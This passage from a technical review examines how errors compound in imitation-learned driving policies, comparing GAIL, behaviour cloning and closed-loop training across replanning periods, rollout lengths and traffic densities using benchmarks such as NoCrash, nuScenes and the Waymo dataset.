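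The two-second figure comes from *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017). The rival method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One is the policy, which drives in a simulator. The other, the discriminator, receives situations paired with actions and learns to tell whether each pair came from a human or from the policy. Write $D(s,a)$ for the probability that it assigns to a human origin. The policy's reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

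$$\tilde r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

which is about 0.1 when $D$ is 10% and 2.3 when $D$ is 90%. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its total reward over a rollout, the discriminator trains again on the new driving, and the cycle repeats. A car that drifts towards the edge of the road gets into positions that human drivers rarely occupy, which makes it easy to tell from a human, and its reward falls. GAIL thus penalises a policy for where it ends up, which cloning does not, but it needs a simulator for the policy to practise in.

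Kuefler and colleagues used 45 minutes of recorded traffic from each of two highways, US 101 in Los Angeles and Interstate 80 near San Francisco. Ten times a second, each policy received the car's speed, its position in the lane and the readings of 20 simulated range-finder beams, and chose an acceleration and a turn rate. The other cars repeated their recorded motion, but braked if they were about to hit the policy's car from behind. Each policy drove 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each because it sampled its actions from a learned distribution. The inputs did not include the previous action. Earlier versions had relied on it too heavily, and replacing it with random noise early in training, much as Pomerleau had done with ALVINN, did not fix this.

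Kuefler and colleagues measured how far the car's position, speed and distance from the lane centre differed from the recorded human's over the first five seconds of each drive. The methods' error curves cross at about two seconds, so the errors of a method that imitates better before that point and worse after it must be growing faster. This crossing is more informative than the rise in the curves, because position error can grow even when the driving is good. Distance from the lane centre is a better guide to dangerous drift, and GAIL's error on that measure stayed close to half a metre throughout.

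Over the full ten seconds, the GAIL policies collided less and spent less time off the road than comparable clones. The off-road result is more reliable, because replayed traffic can inflate collision rates but does not push a car off the road. A hand-written controller that should never hit anything collided about as often as the GAIL policy with a memory of past observations, probably because the replayed cars could not fully react to it. The GAIL policies were also trained in the simulator used for the tests, while the clones were not. The comparison shows that much of the clones' error was avoidable, but some of GAIL's advantage may come from training in that simulator.

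Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) extended the curves to 20 seconds in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and found that GAIL policies trained to control one car at a time also began to accumulate error rapidly. Policies trained to control many cars at once did better.

Different kinds of error can grow at different rates. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a test on a simulated oval track where each car had one of four driving styles, such as tailgating. A model had to continue a recorded drive for 30 seconds. GAIL preserved the differences in style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards average driving. A model trained only on recordings kept to an appropriate speed but went off the road, a failure that a plot of speed error alone would have missed.

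### Replanning every six, two or half a second

Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, varied the replanning period while keeping the rollout at six seconds. Their models are trajectory predictors, networks that output several possible six-second paths for a car and give each a probability. The car follows the most probable path for one replanning period, then the network predicts again from where the car has ended up. A rollout takes one prediction with a six-second period, three with a two-second period, and twelve with a half-second period. Other road users repeat their recorded motion.

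The tests used three datasets. Sensors on cars recorded nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and drones filmed the intersections in DeepScenario. The table gives results, in percent, for networks trained with the standard open-loop method, which uses only recorded situations.

| Dataset | Measure | Replans every 6 s | Every 2 s | Every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Collisions | 2.97 | 2.49 | 3.95 |
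| nuScenes | Off-road | 1.02 | 1.13 | 5.65 |
| DeepScenario | Collisions | 2.23 | 1.75 | 4.46 |
| DeepScenario | Off-road | 7.26 | 5.64 | 22.28 |
| Argoverse 2 | Collisions | 1.64 | 1.98 | 2.84 |
| Argoverse 2 | Off-road | 11.76 | 13.66 | 16.67 |

On nuScenes and DeepScenario, collisions were least common at the middle replanning period. With a six-second period, the plan does not change if the car ahead brakes unexpectedly after two seconds. With a half-second period, the car can respond, but eleven of the twelve predictions start from a position the network itself produced, so its errors have many more chances to affect later predictions.

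The network's inputs include the car's recent motion, and with frequent replanning, more and more of that motion comes from the network's own predictions rather than from a human. If the network mostly extends the motion it receives, it will also extend its own mistakes. Part of the rise at half a second may be a form of causal confusion, but the experiment doesn't separate this from compounding errors.

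A simple formula illustrates the trade-off. Let $P$ be the replanning period in seconds. The average age of the plan is proportional to $P$, and the number of predictions in a fixed rollout is proportional to $1/P$. If each contributes separately to collisions, the collision rate is

$$c + aP + \frac{b}{P}$$

The three nuScenes collision rates give $c = 1.45$, $a = 0.22$ and $b = 1.19$, which puts the best period at $\sqrt{b/a}$, or about 2.3 seconds. Three constants can always fit three points, so this fit does not test the formula. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026), a companion paper, also gives nuScenes collision rates for periods of 3, 1.5 and 1 seconds. The formula predicts 2.51, 2.58 and 2.87%, and the measured rates were 2.69, 2.53 and 2.74%. This supports a trade-off, though not the exact form of the curve.

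The best replanning period differs between datasets. On Argoverse 2, both failure rates rose with each increase in replanning frequency. When the network planned only once, its most probable path ended 4.44 metres from the recorded one on average, compared with 7.17 metres on nuScenes and 7.50 on DeepScenario. A more accurate initial plan loses less by being followed for longer, so there was less to gain from replanning. Yadav and colleagues think the more frequent recordings helped, with ten positions per second instead of two. They also used a different network on this dataset, so the cause remains uncertain.

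Yadav and Meisen found a much steeper rise at one dense intersection in Frankfurt, also from DeepScenario. The collision rate was 1.43% when the policy replanned every six seconds, 3.19% at two seconds, 10.13% at one second and 14.04% at half a second. This rise had no dip in the middle, unlike the DeepScenario results in the table. The effect of replanning therefore depends on which scenes a test includes, even within one dataset.

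### Training from the network's own positions

The clearest evidence that errors accumulate comes from comparing these networks with others of the same design that were trained to recover from drift. To train this closed-loop version, Yadav and colleagues first have the network propose paths from a recorded situation and pick the one closest to what the human did. The car follows that path for two seconds, the network predicts again from the new position, and two seconds later it predicts a third time. Training compares all three predictions with the human's original path, so the later two teach the network to return to that path after drifting.

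For the path that the car follows, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N} \lambda_n \sum_{t=nk+1}^{H} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_n)$$

where $x_n$ is the situation at the start of prediction $n$, $y_t$ is the human's position at time step $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to that position. $H$ is the number of steps in the plan, $k$ the number driven between predictions, and $\lambda_n$ a weight. On nuScenes, which has two steps per second, $H$ is 12, $k$ is 4 and $N$ is 2. The term with $n = 0$ is ordinary training on recorded situations. Only that term's prediction also trains the probabilities of the alternative paths, because the later positions result from following just one of them.

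| Dataset | Measure | Replans every 6 s | Every 2 s | Every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Collisions | 2.96 | 2.38 | 3.08 |
| nuScenes | Off-road | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.86 |
| DeepScenario | Collisions | 1.90 | 1.33 | 2.92 |
| DeepScenario | Off-road | 6.03 | 4.72 | 8.62 |
| Argoverse 2 | Collisions | 1.69 | 1.87 | 2.35 |
| Argoverse 2 | Off-road | 11.99 | 13.13 | 15.07 |

With a single six-second plan, the two training methods gave similar results. When the policy replanned every half second, closed-loop training reduced collisions by 22% on nuScenes, 35% on DeepScenario and 17% on Argoverse 2, and reduced off-road driving by 67%, 61% and 10% respectively.

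With half-second replanning on nuScenes, the two collision curves were indistinguishable for the first 1.5 seconds, then separated until they were 1.7 percentage points apart at six seconds. (The gap in the tables is only 0.87 points, apparently because those rates are averages over the whole rollout.) This delay suggests that the networks differ in how they handle their own earlier errors, since the curves would have differed from the start if closed-loop training had made every prediction better.

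The way the cars left the road also points to a gradual accumulation of errors. With half-second replanning on nuScenes, the network with standard training had an off-road rate of 5.65%, but violations of the sideways comfort limits were negligible for both networks, so its car must mostly have drifted off slowly rather than swerved. Violations of the limit on forward jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, were less common with closed-loop training (0.10%) than with standard training (0.44%). This is despite the fact that closed-loop training might be expected to cause sudden corrections, since its target is the original path even when the car is some distance from it.

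These results depend partly on the car following the same one of the proposed paths throughout a training rollout. In a variant, the network could switch at each prediction to whichever path was closest to the human's. With half-second replanning, the variant's final position error was 12.51 metres instead of 7.88, and its collision rate was 3.50% instead of 3.08%. With two-second replanning, its collision rate was lower, at 1.92% instead of 2.38%, but its position errors were larger.

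Training also treats each drifted position as fixed. Otherwise, it could reduce the error of a later prediction by changing an earlier one, so that the car arrives somewhere from which the future is easier to predict. The network would then avoid hard positions in training without learning to recover from them. Yadav and colleagues trained networks with and without this restriction, using periods of 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds. Each network trained without it collided least at exactly the period used in its training, while those trained with it also did well at shorter periods. This fits their explanation, though others are possible.

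Even with closed-loop training, collisions and off-road driving were more common on all three datasets when the policy replanned every half second than when it replanned every two seconds. In the finer nuScenes comparison by Yadav and Meisen, the best replanning period was two seconds with standard training and one second with closed-loop training.

### How far these results apply to driving

Log replay probably exaggerates some of the differences between the networks. A car that drifts more has more false collisions with replayed cars, and these may account for part of the 1.7-point gap. Off-road rates don't have this problem, and they show a larger relative benefit from closed-loop training on two of the three datasets.

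Reactive traffic would be a better test, but it is difficult to produce. Yadav and Meisen trained one network among cars with learned behaviour that were meant to react to it. With half-second replanning, this network had a collision rate of 3.35%, compared with 3.08% for a network trained among cars that replayed recorded motion. They treated this as a comparison of reactive and non-reactive traffic. Yadav and colleagues report the same figures but conclude that the cars with learned behaviour mostly reproduced their recorded motion, so neither network had trained in truly reactive traffic.

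The networks are also not complete driving policies. They receive no route, so the most probable path may turn left where the human turned right. The simulation places the car exactly on its predicted positions, without a controller to steer it there. Half a second is still a long replanning period compared with the tenth of a second common in nuPlan tests. If the trend continued, replanning that often would do more harm, but the experiment doesn't cover periods that short.

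### From four seconds to a minute

Six seconds is also a short drive. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) compared tests of different lengths using a planner that received no information about current traffic. The planner was a modified version of DrivoR, a camera-based planner trained partly by imitation, with the camera input replaced by stored image features from earlier drives past the same place. This "memory planner" still had information about the road layout and its own speed.

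On NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan, the memory planner got 91.1 points out of 100 and the camera planner 93.7. On Bench2Drive, where the car drives whole routes in the CARLA simulator, the memory planner got 34.7 points and the camera planner 61.0. The memory planner completed 9.5% of routes successfully, and these took 79 seconds on average. The difference in collisions between the two planners grew with the distance driven.

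But the two benchmarks differ in more than length. The RealEngine simulator allows a better comparison, with open-loop and closed-loop tests of the same short duration on 14 reconstructed NAVSIM scenes. The memory planner scored 87.1 in open loop and 72.3 in closed loop, while the camera planner scored 86.6 and 88.2. Löwens and colleagues attribute the memory planner's drop to its inputs. At the start of a scene, the recorded speed and acceleration can reveal that the human is already braking. In closed loop, the planner's own motion replaces that clue after the first step, so this failure can occur even in a short drive. The camera planner's score did not drop in closed loop, although 14 scenes are too few to rule out a small effect.

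A long rollout is not always harder, and how much it exposes a weakness depends on what happens during the drive. In HUGSIM, another reconstruction of recorded scenes, the memory planner's episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, yet it scored 32.2 against 36.4 for the camera planner. Löwens and colleagues suggest that the routes were too straight and simple to reveal much difference.

Researchers who simulate whole traffic scenes have tested still longer rollouts. The best-known benchmark for this, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, has a learned model control every road user for eight seconds. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) extends the rollouts to 60 seconds. SMART, a model trained to predict each road user's next recorded movement, had a collision rate of 0.35% and an off-road rate of 2.06%. TrafficBots v1.5, another learned model, had rates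 of 25.07% and 15.26%. SMART's training is close to behaviour cloning, so this is evidence that such a model can keep traffic fairly stable for a minute, but rates at a single length don't show how quickly errors grow.

Long rollouts are hard to score. *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (2025), which runs simulations for 30 seconds, notes that road users enter and leave during that time, so many simulated ones have no recorded counterpart. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) points out that some models never add new road users, which biases their results because the streets gradually empty and collisions become less likely. A collision rate that stays low for a minute may therefore reflect thinning traffic rather than stable driving.

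### Errors that repeat and errors that cancel

Small errors build up faster over a long drive when they point in the same direction. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second for 25 seconds, and each of the 250 decisions moves the car one centimetre sideways. If all the errors point the same way, the car ends up 2.5 metres off its path. If each error is equally likely to go left or right, independently of the others, the car typically ends up about 16 centimetres off ($\sqrt{250}$).

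In *CCIL*, Guo, Jing and colleagues (2023) give this as a likely reason why information about a car's own motion harms long drives. They ran 25-second rollouts in log replay on the Lyft dataset, recorded in Palo Alto. Their policy predicts the car's future positions from the road, the goal and the other road users, but not from the car's past positions. They also add random noise to the origin of the policy's coordinate system, which makes the car's motion harder to infer indirectly.

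| Change to the policy | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.32% | 0.62% |
| Noise removed | 7.08% | 2.86% |
| Past positions added, but hidden half the time in training | 14.05% | 5.02% |
| Past positions added | 20.29% | 19.18% |

"Off-road" here means more than two metres to the side of the human's path. Guo and colleagues suggest that a policy with information about its own motion tends to repeat its last error, which pushes the car steadily to one side, while a policy without it makes less consistent errors, which cause small oscillations around the right path. The oscillations make the ride less comfortable. Accelerations were uncomfortably high in 4.33% of time steps with the noise and 0.89% without it. Guo and colleagues did not measure the direction of successive errors, so the explanation remains a hypothesis, though it would fit with latching, which also makes errors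 persist.

An experiment on nuPlan supports the idea that persistence matters. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same imitation planner that differed only in their random seeds, then let two copies alternate from one decision to the next. In 1,118 log-replay scenarios with the planTF planner, one copy alone collided in 84 scenarios and the other in 73. When the two alternated, they collided in 65.

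The improvement came mainly from the 81 scenarios in which only one of the copies failed. If alternation had averaged the two copies' outcomes, about 40 of these would still have ended in a collision, but only 26 did. Alternation does not make either copy more accurate at any single decision, so the gain must come from how one decision affects the next. For example, one copy may correct a drift that the other would have continued. Alternating at every decision also worked better than switching less often.

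The benefit is modest. For Pluto, a stronger planner, alternation added an average of 0.85 points out of 100 over all pairs of copies. In their main results, Li and colleagues used the same scenarios to choose the best pair and to report its score, which probably inflates that score, although most pairs still improved when they chose the copies on separate scenarios. Alternating between saved versions from a single training run added only 0.20 points, perhaps because their errors were too alike. During training, Pluto's open-loop score rose steadily while its closed-loop scores fluctuated. Its open-loop score was best after 24 rounds of training, but it drove best in reactive traffic after 18.

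### The length of the plan

There is much less evidence on plan length. *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation* (2025) presents RoAD, a traffic model that maintains a plan of 15 or 20 steps and updates it as the scene unfolds. The average displacement error was 0.695 for a model that predicts one step at a time, 0.673 for RoAD with a 15-step plan and 0.654 with a 20-step plan. But the 20-step version had a slightly higher collision rate than the 15-step version, and in one example it failed to react where the 15-step version avoided a collision. Longer plans seem to help a model anticipate and stay on course, but also to make it somewhat less responsive.

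The same comparison includes DJINN, a model that generates the whole scene at once. Its displacement error was 0.388, compared with 0.692 for a version that replanned after every step. This resembles the effect of frequent replanning on the trajectory predictors, although a larger displacement error does not necessarily mean worse driving.

### Which kind of horizon matters

The evidence is strongest for the rollout horizon. Cloning fell behind GAIL after about two seconds on the highway, and standard training fell behind closed-loop training after 1.5 seconds on nuScenes. In each comparison, both methods were tested in the same traffic over the same time, so the gap can't be explained by later seconds being harder for every method. Both findings come from short drives, and the 60-second simulations suggest that the decline need not continue at the same rate.

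Replanning more often can increase or reduce errors. On nuScenes and in the broader DeepScenario test, collisions became less common when the replanning period fell from six seconds to two, but more common when it fell further to half a second. On Argoverse 2 and at the Frankfurt intersection, every reduction made results worse. The RoAD results are too limited to show whether longer plans increase or reduce errors.

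We also can't tell from these measurements whether errors grow linearly or quadratically with the number of decisions, which is the quantity used in the worst-case bounds. Going from three predictions to twelve would multiply the total error by 4 under linear growth and by 16 under quadratic growth. With standard training, the off-road rate rose by a factor of 5.0 on nuScenes, 4.0 on DeepScenario and 1.2 on Argoverse 2, which looks closer to linear. But some cars leave the road even when they follow a single plan. Subtracting that baseline on nuScenes leaves an increase from 0.11 to 4.63 percentage points, a factor of about 42, and the 0.11 is smaller than the variation between training runs. On DeepScenario, the same subtraction gives a negative number at two seconds. Estimating the growth rate would require many more replanning periods and a way to separate errors that feed back from errors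 already present in the original plan.

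## How failures grow with the number of road users

Cloned policies fail far more often in heavy traffic than on empty roads. In the best-known test, one policy completed 97% of its drives in an empty town and 42% in dense traffic. However, dense traffic gives any driver more chances to fail, and the scripted expert that the policy copied also failed often there. There is much less evidence that errors compound faster in dense traffic, or that cloned policies rely more on misleading inputs there.

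### Success at three levels of traffic

These figures come from NoCrash, the CARLA benchmark that Codevilla, Santana and colleagues presented in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. The car drives between the same 25 pairs of start and end points in empty, regular and dense traffic. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit and without a significant collision. Running a red light doesn't count as a failure unless it leads to a crash. All the training data comes from a town with 2.9 kilometres of road. The tests also use a second town, with 1.4 kilometres of road, and two kinds of weather absent from the training data.

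The policy, CILRS, receives one front camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs steering, throttle and brake. Codevilla and colleagues trained it on ten hours of driving by a scripted expert. The expert drives at 35 kilometres per hour in the centre of its lane, slows to about 15 for turns, and stops for any pedestrian or leading car within five metres. It never overtakes or changes lanes. For a fifth of the time, software pushed the steering off course, and the training data included the expert's corrections.

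The table gives the percentage of drives that succeeded.

| Conditions | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97 | 83 | 42 |
| New weather | 96 | 77 | 47 |
| New town | 66 | 49 | 23 |
| New town and new weather | 90 | 56 | 24 |

In the training town, dense traffic lowered the success rate by 55 percentage points, whereas changing both the town and the weather, without any traffic, lowered it by only 7. The drop isn't unique to plain cloning, since the other methods also did much worse in dense traffic, including some that had extra supervision about the scene's contents. The empty new town was harder in familiar weather than in new weather, which is hard to explain and is a reason for some caution when comparing the rows.

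*Learning Robust Driving Policies* (Geiger, 2020) lists 0, 65 and 220 cars and pedestrians for the three settings, apparently in the new town. That would be about 46 per kilometre of road in regular traffic and 157 in dense traffic. The training recordings had between 80 and 170 cars and pedestrians in the larger town, or 28 to 59 per kilometre. Dense traffic in the new town was therefore more than two and a half times as crowded as the densest training recordings, so the test combines the effects of high density and of density not seen in training.

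### From success rates to failure rates

Success rates can't fall below zero, which makes it hard to compare drops that start from different levels. A failure rate per route avoids this problem. Suppose that events that end a drive happen at random, independently of one another, with an average of $\lambda$ per route. The chance of completing a route without any is $e^{-\lambda}$, so

$$\lambda = -\ln(\text{success rate})$$

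In the training conditions, $\lambda$ rises from 0.03 in the empty town to 0.19 in regular traffic and then 0.87 in dense traffic, a 28-fold increase. With a new town and new weather, it rises from 0.11 to 0.58 and then 1.43, a 14-fold increase.

This calculation assumes that failures are equally likely at every point on every route, which is unrealistic because junctions are harder than straight roads. It also treats running out of time as a sudden event, like a collision. The 28-fold figure is especially fragile because its denominator is very small. If the policy had succeeded on 95% of the empty drives instead of 97%, the increase would be 17-fold, and at 99% it would be 86-fold.

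The failure rate can also rise sharply without the policy handling each encounter any worse. With a new town and new weather, regular traffic adds 0.47 to the failure rate of the empty town, and dense traffic adds 1.32, or 2.8 times as much. By Geiger's counts, dense traffic has 3.4 times as many road users as regular traffic, so the number of added failures per road user was roughly constant or slightly lower in dense traffic. A policy that mishandles a fixed share of its encounters would produce much the same pattern.

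Density and drive length also interact in a way that can look like compounding. If a route became twice as long and the failure rate per kilometre stayed the same, the success rate would fall from 97% to 94% in the empty training town and from 42% to 18% in dense traffic. The drop would be much larger in traffic, even though no mistake had made another more likely. To detect compounding, a test has to show that the failure rate rises during the drive, or rises faster than it does for a policy that recovers well. NoCrash can't show this because it reports only how each drive ended.

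### How the expert fares

The scripted expert has a complete map and knows where every road user is, so its failures give some idea of how hard the traffic is for a driver without the clone's perception errors. Geiger reports results for both the expert and the clone in the new town.

| Traffic | Clone succeeds | Expert succeeds | Clone's failure rate $\lambda$ | Expert's failure rate $\lambda$ |
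|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66% | 96% | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Regular | 49% | 91% | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Dense | 23% | 41% | 1.47 | 0.89 |

From empty to regular traffic, the clone's failure rate rose by 0.30 and the expert's by only 0.05. From regular to dense traffic, the two rates rose by similar amounts, 0.76 for the clone and 0.80 for the expert. The increase from empty to regular traffic is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the clone than the much larger increase in dense traffic.

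The expert's failures can't simply be subtracted from the clone's, because the two often fail for different reasons. Geiger notes that the expert often fails when other vehicles clog the road, but a clone that has already crashed never reaches the traffic jam. Still, the clone's 23% success rate seems less poor when compared with the expert's 41% instead of a perfect score.

The expert also did much better in the dense training town than in the new town, succeeding on 71% of drives compared with 41%. A clone succeeded on 45% in the training town. The expert has a full map of the new town, so its drop there must come from harder traffic or routes. Some of the clone's drop probably comes from the same cause rather than from a failure to generalise.

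In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the problem to the time limit. NoCrash sets the limit to the time needed to drive the shortest route at 5 kilometres per hour. This is seven times as long as the expert would need at its normal speed, but it does not account for traffic. A car that obeys the rules waits five to eight seconds on average at each red light, gives way to many pedestrians, and may get stuck behind vehicles that never move.

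Prakash and colleagues tested this by letting the expert ignore traffic lights. It ran out of time much less often, so its success rate in dense traffic rose even though it had more collisions. The benchmark thus penalises caution most where traffic is heaviest. They suggest setting the time limit at 1.5 or 2 times the expert's own time on the same route, and reporting collisions alongside success rates.

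### The inertia problem

In NoCrash, the clearest sign of causal confusion is a car that stops and doesn't start again. If a car waits 20 seconds at a red light, a recording with ten steps per second contains about 200 examples that pair zero speed with no throttle, and only one of the car setting off. The policy can learn that a stationary car should stay stationary, whatever the light shows. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and they count a drive as an inertia failure if the car is stationary with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time runs out.

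Their remedy is to make the network predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as choose an action. The part of the network that processes the image then has to pick up visual cues related to speed, such as free space ahead, curves and traffic lights. The policy can use these cues to choose actions, so it depends less on the measured speed. This helped, but some cars still failed to restart.

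Inertia failures became more common as Codevilla and colleagues increased the training data. The table, from the same paper's breakdown of failures, gives the percentage of drives in the new town with new weather that ended in a collision or a timeout. The timeouts include inertia failures.

| Training data | Outcome | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Collision | 5 | 37 | 59 |
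| 10 hours | Timeout | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| 100 hours | Collision | 3 | 29 | 50 |
| 100 hours | Timeout | 42 | 28 | 37 |

On empty roads, timeouts rose from 4% to 42% with the larger dataset. No other vehicle could have blocked the car there. The car was also unlikely to be waiting at traffic lights, because the policy trained on more data ran 78% of red lights, compared with 64% for the other policy. Most of these timeouts were therefore probably inertia failures.

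Whether inertia gets worse with traffic is much less clear. With 100 hours of data, timeouts were most common on empty roads. With ten hours, they rose from 4% to 17% as traffic increased. Collisions complicate the comparison, because a car that crashes early cannot stall later. Among drives without a collision, timeouts rose from 4% on empty roads to 40% in dense traffic with ten hours of data, and from 43% to 75% with 100 hours. These increases could mean that cars stall more often when they have to stop more often, but congestion can also cause timeouts, and the expert gets stuck in the same streets too.

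Inertia can't explain any of the drop in the training town. With ten hours of data, 1.3% of drives timed out both on empty roads and in dense traffic, while the share that ended in a collision rose from 1.3% to 56%. Prakash and colleagues found that a similar clone's common failures in dense traffic were hitting pedestrians, hitting vehicles and running red lights. In most of these failures, the policy didn't brake enough. A policy that keeps applying the throttle because it was already doing so would brake too little, but so would one that fails to detect a pedestrian.

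If inertia caused the density effect and speed prediction worked mainly by reducing inertia, speed prediction should prevent a larger share of failures in heavier traffic. In the training conditions, the share instead fell from about 60% on empty roads to 40% in regular traffic and 20% in dense traffic. With a new town and new weather, the shares were about 70%, 4% and 13%. Speed prediction may also improve the policy in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of inertia. The NoCrash results therefore show that causal confusion occurs and that failures increase with density, but not that causal confusion itself increases with density.

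The type of failure also depends on the random seed used in training. Codevilla and colleagues tested two policies that differed only in their seed in dense traffic. One often drove into the vehicle in front, while the other crashed less but tended to stop for no reason and ran out of time more often. Over 12 training runs, the variation in success rate was 4% in the empty town, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic, even though the image network was pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Geiger reports an average success rate of only 14.6% over five training runs of a similar clone, tested in dense traffic in the new town and in a wider range of new weather. A dense-traffic result from a single trained policy is therefore a rough estimate.

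### When more of the drivers are learned

Traffic can also become harder to drive in without becoming heavier, if learned policies replace the human drivers. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, tested this on the highway recordings that Kuefler and colleagues had used. They put a learned policy in control of more and more of the recorded vehicles and let the rest replay their recorded motion. Each drive lasted 20 seconds, or 200 decisions. The experiment varied the number of learned drivers while keeping the total number of vehicles the same, so it did not test the effect of crowding.

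The study compared two versions of GAIL, which rewards a policy for driving that a second network can't tell from a human's. In the single-agent version, the policy controlled one car during training while all the others replayed recordings. In the multi-agent version, called PS-GAIL, one policy controlled many cars at once, each with its own observations. The number of controlled cars increased by ten every 200 training rounds until it reached 100.

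As the number of controlled vehicles grew, the single-agent policy's distance from the recorded driving increased rapidly, while the multi-agent policy's increased much more slowly. With 100 controlled vehicles, the multi-agent policy also had fewer collisions, less off-road driving and less hard braking. These measures matter because distance from the recording should increase even for good drivers, who have to leave their recorded paths once a neighbour leaves its own.

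Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the difference to covariate shift. The single-agent policy had only driven among human-driven cars. When it also controls the neighbouring cars, they behave slightly differently from humans, which puts each car in unfamiliar situations and causes more errors. Errors that begin in one car can therefore compound in another.

For example, suppose each learned driver in a line of cars brakes 10% harder than the car in front. If the first car brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the twentieth car behind it brakes at 6.7, which is an emergency stop. If every fourth car replays its recording, the braking passes through only three learned cars and reaches 1.3. The replayed car behind them does not react, so the chain ends there, though possibly with a collision. If each driver instead braked 10% less hard than the car in front, the braking would fade to 0.12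 by the twentieth car.

Neither version of GAIL is behaviour cloning, since both train in a simulator. But even a policy that had practised driving and learned to correct its own mistakes did badly when the cars around it made unfamiliar mistakes. A cloned policy has had no such practice, so it would probably be at least as vulnerable. This matters mostly for simulated traffic, or for a future in which many cars run the same software. The result is only weak evidence about one cloned car among many human drivers.

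### Road users that should not matter

Most road users in a busy scene have no effect on what a driver does. If a policy responds to them anyway, crowding could make its causal confusion worse. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested for such responses by deleting irrelevant road users from recorded scenes and checking whether predictions changed.

Human labellers watched 20-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every road user that affected the recording car's driving at any time. Five people labelled each scene. They were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as causal if any one of them marked it. Even so, on average only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Causal road users were on average 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than vehicles or pedestrians.

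The tested networks were trajectory predictors, which proposed six possible paths for the recording car. The error $m_i$ in scene $i$ is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. If $m_i'$ is the error after the deletion, the measure of sensitivity is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| m_i' - m_i \right|$$

which counts improvements as well as deteriorations. If the error rises by 10 centimetres in one scene and falls by 10 in another, the average error stays the same, but the sensitivity is 10 centimetres. The table gives the average sensitivity of the networks.

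| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
| Stationary | 0.089 m |
| Non-causal, but only as many as there were causal | 0.051 m |

Removing a given number of causal road users changed the error almost three times as much as removing the same number of non-causal ones, so the networks had learned a good deal about which road users matter. But there were so many non-causal road users that removing all of them changed the error nearly as much as removing all the causal ones. The change in error also grew with the share of non-causal road users removed.

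For individual networks, deleting all the non-causal road users changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original size, counting both increases and decreases. The average error rose by only 2% to 8%, because predictions improved in 43% of the scenes. The error changed very little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few.

In one scene, deleting the irrelevant vehicles made the network stop predicting the right turn that the car actually made. Some predictions did not follow the road layout after the deletions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that networks may use other vehicles to infer where the road goes, even though they also receive a detailed map. This would be a form of causal confusion, since a row of parked cars correlates with the driver's path without causing it.

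Alternatively, the altered scenes may have been unfamiliar because scenes with few road users were rare in the training data. Training on altered scenes should help in either case. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary road users during training, sensitivity fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and the error on the original scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. Dropping both stationary and moving road users reduced sensitivity less and raised the error on the original scenes to 0.948 metres, perhaps because it removed more road users that mattered.

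The labels are probably least reliable in heavy traffic. In a queue of cars, the labellers had to mark only the one directly in front, although a human driver may respond to brake lights further ahead. Some "non-causal" deletions may therefore have removed useful information. The test shows that irrelevant road users can influence predictions and that their combined influence is considerable. But it removes road users rather than adding them, and no network drove a car, so it doesn't show that irrelevant road users cause more crashes in denser traffic.

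### Why a crowd might cause more failures

Meeting more road users explains much of the rise in failures with traffic density, but not all of it. In the NoCrash training town, the share of drives that ended in a collision with something other than a vehicle or pedestrian rose from 1.3% on empty roads to 4.7% in regular traffic and 13.3% in dense traffic. The policy trained on 100 hours had almost the same pattern. Traffic must have made the driving itself worse, because dense traffic doesn't add walls or poles, and the car had less time to hit them when so many drives ended early in other collisions. In the new town, where such collisions were already common on empty roads, they didn't increase with traffic.

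Smaller margins can turn harmless errors into collisions. A car that points one degree off line at 10 metres per second drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres each second. With 75 centimetres of free space it has more than four seconds to correct the drift, but with 30 centimetres it has less than two. Smaller margins therefore make more mistakes irreversible, which raises $u$ in the earlier bounds. In dense traffic, a given steering error may show up in a shorter drive. Crowding may also cause collisions before the error has time to compound, and the failure rate would then be high from the start of the drive instead of rising during it.

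Crowded scenes are also more varied. If each nearby road user can be doing one of five things, such as braking or turning, two road users give 25 combinations and eight give about 390,000. Ten hours of recordings at ten steps per second contain 360,000 moments, an average of about 14,000 per combination with two road users and less than one with eight. A good network doesn't have to learn every combination separately, since it can ignore distant cars and treat similar ones alike, but the results of Roelofs and colleagues suggest that networks do this imperfectly.

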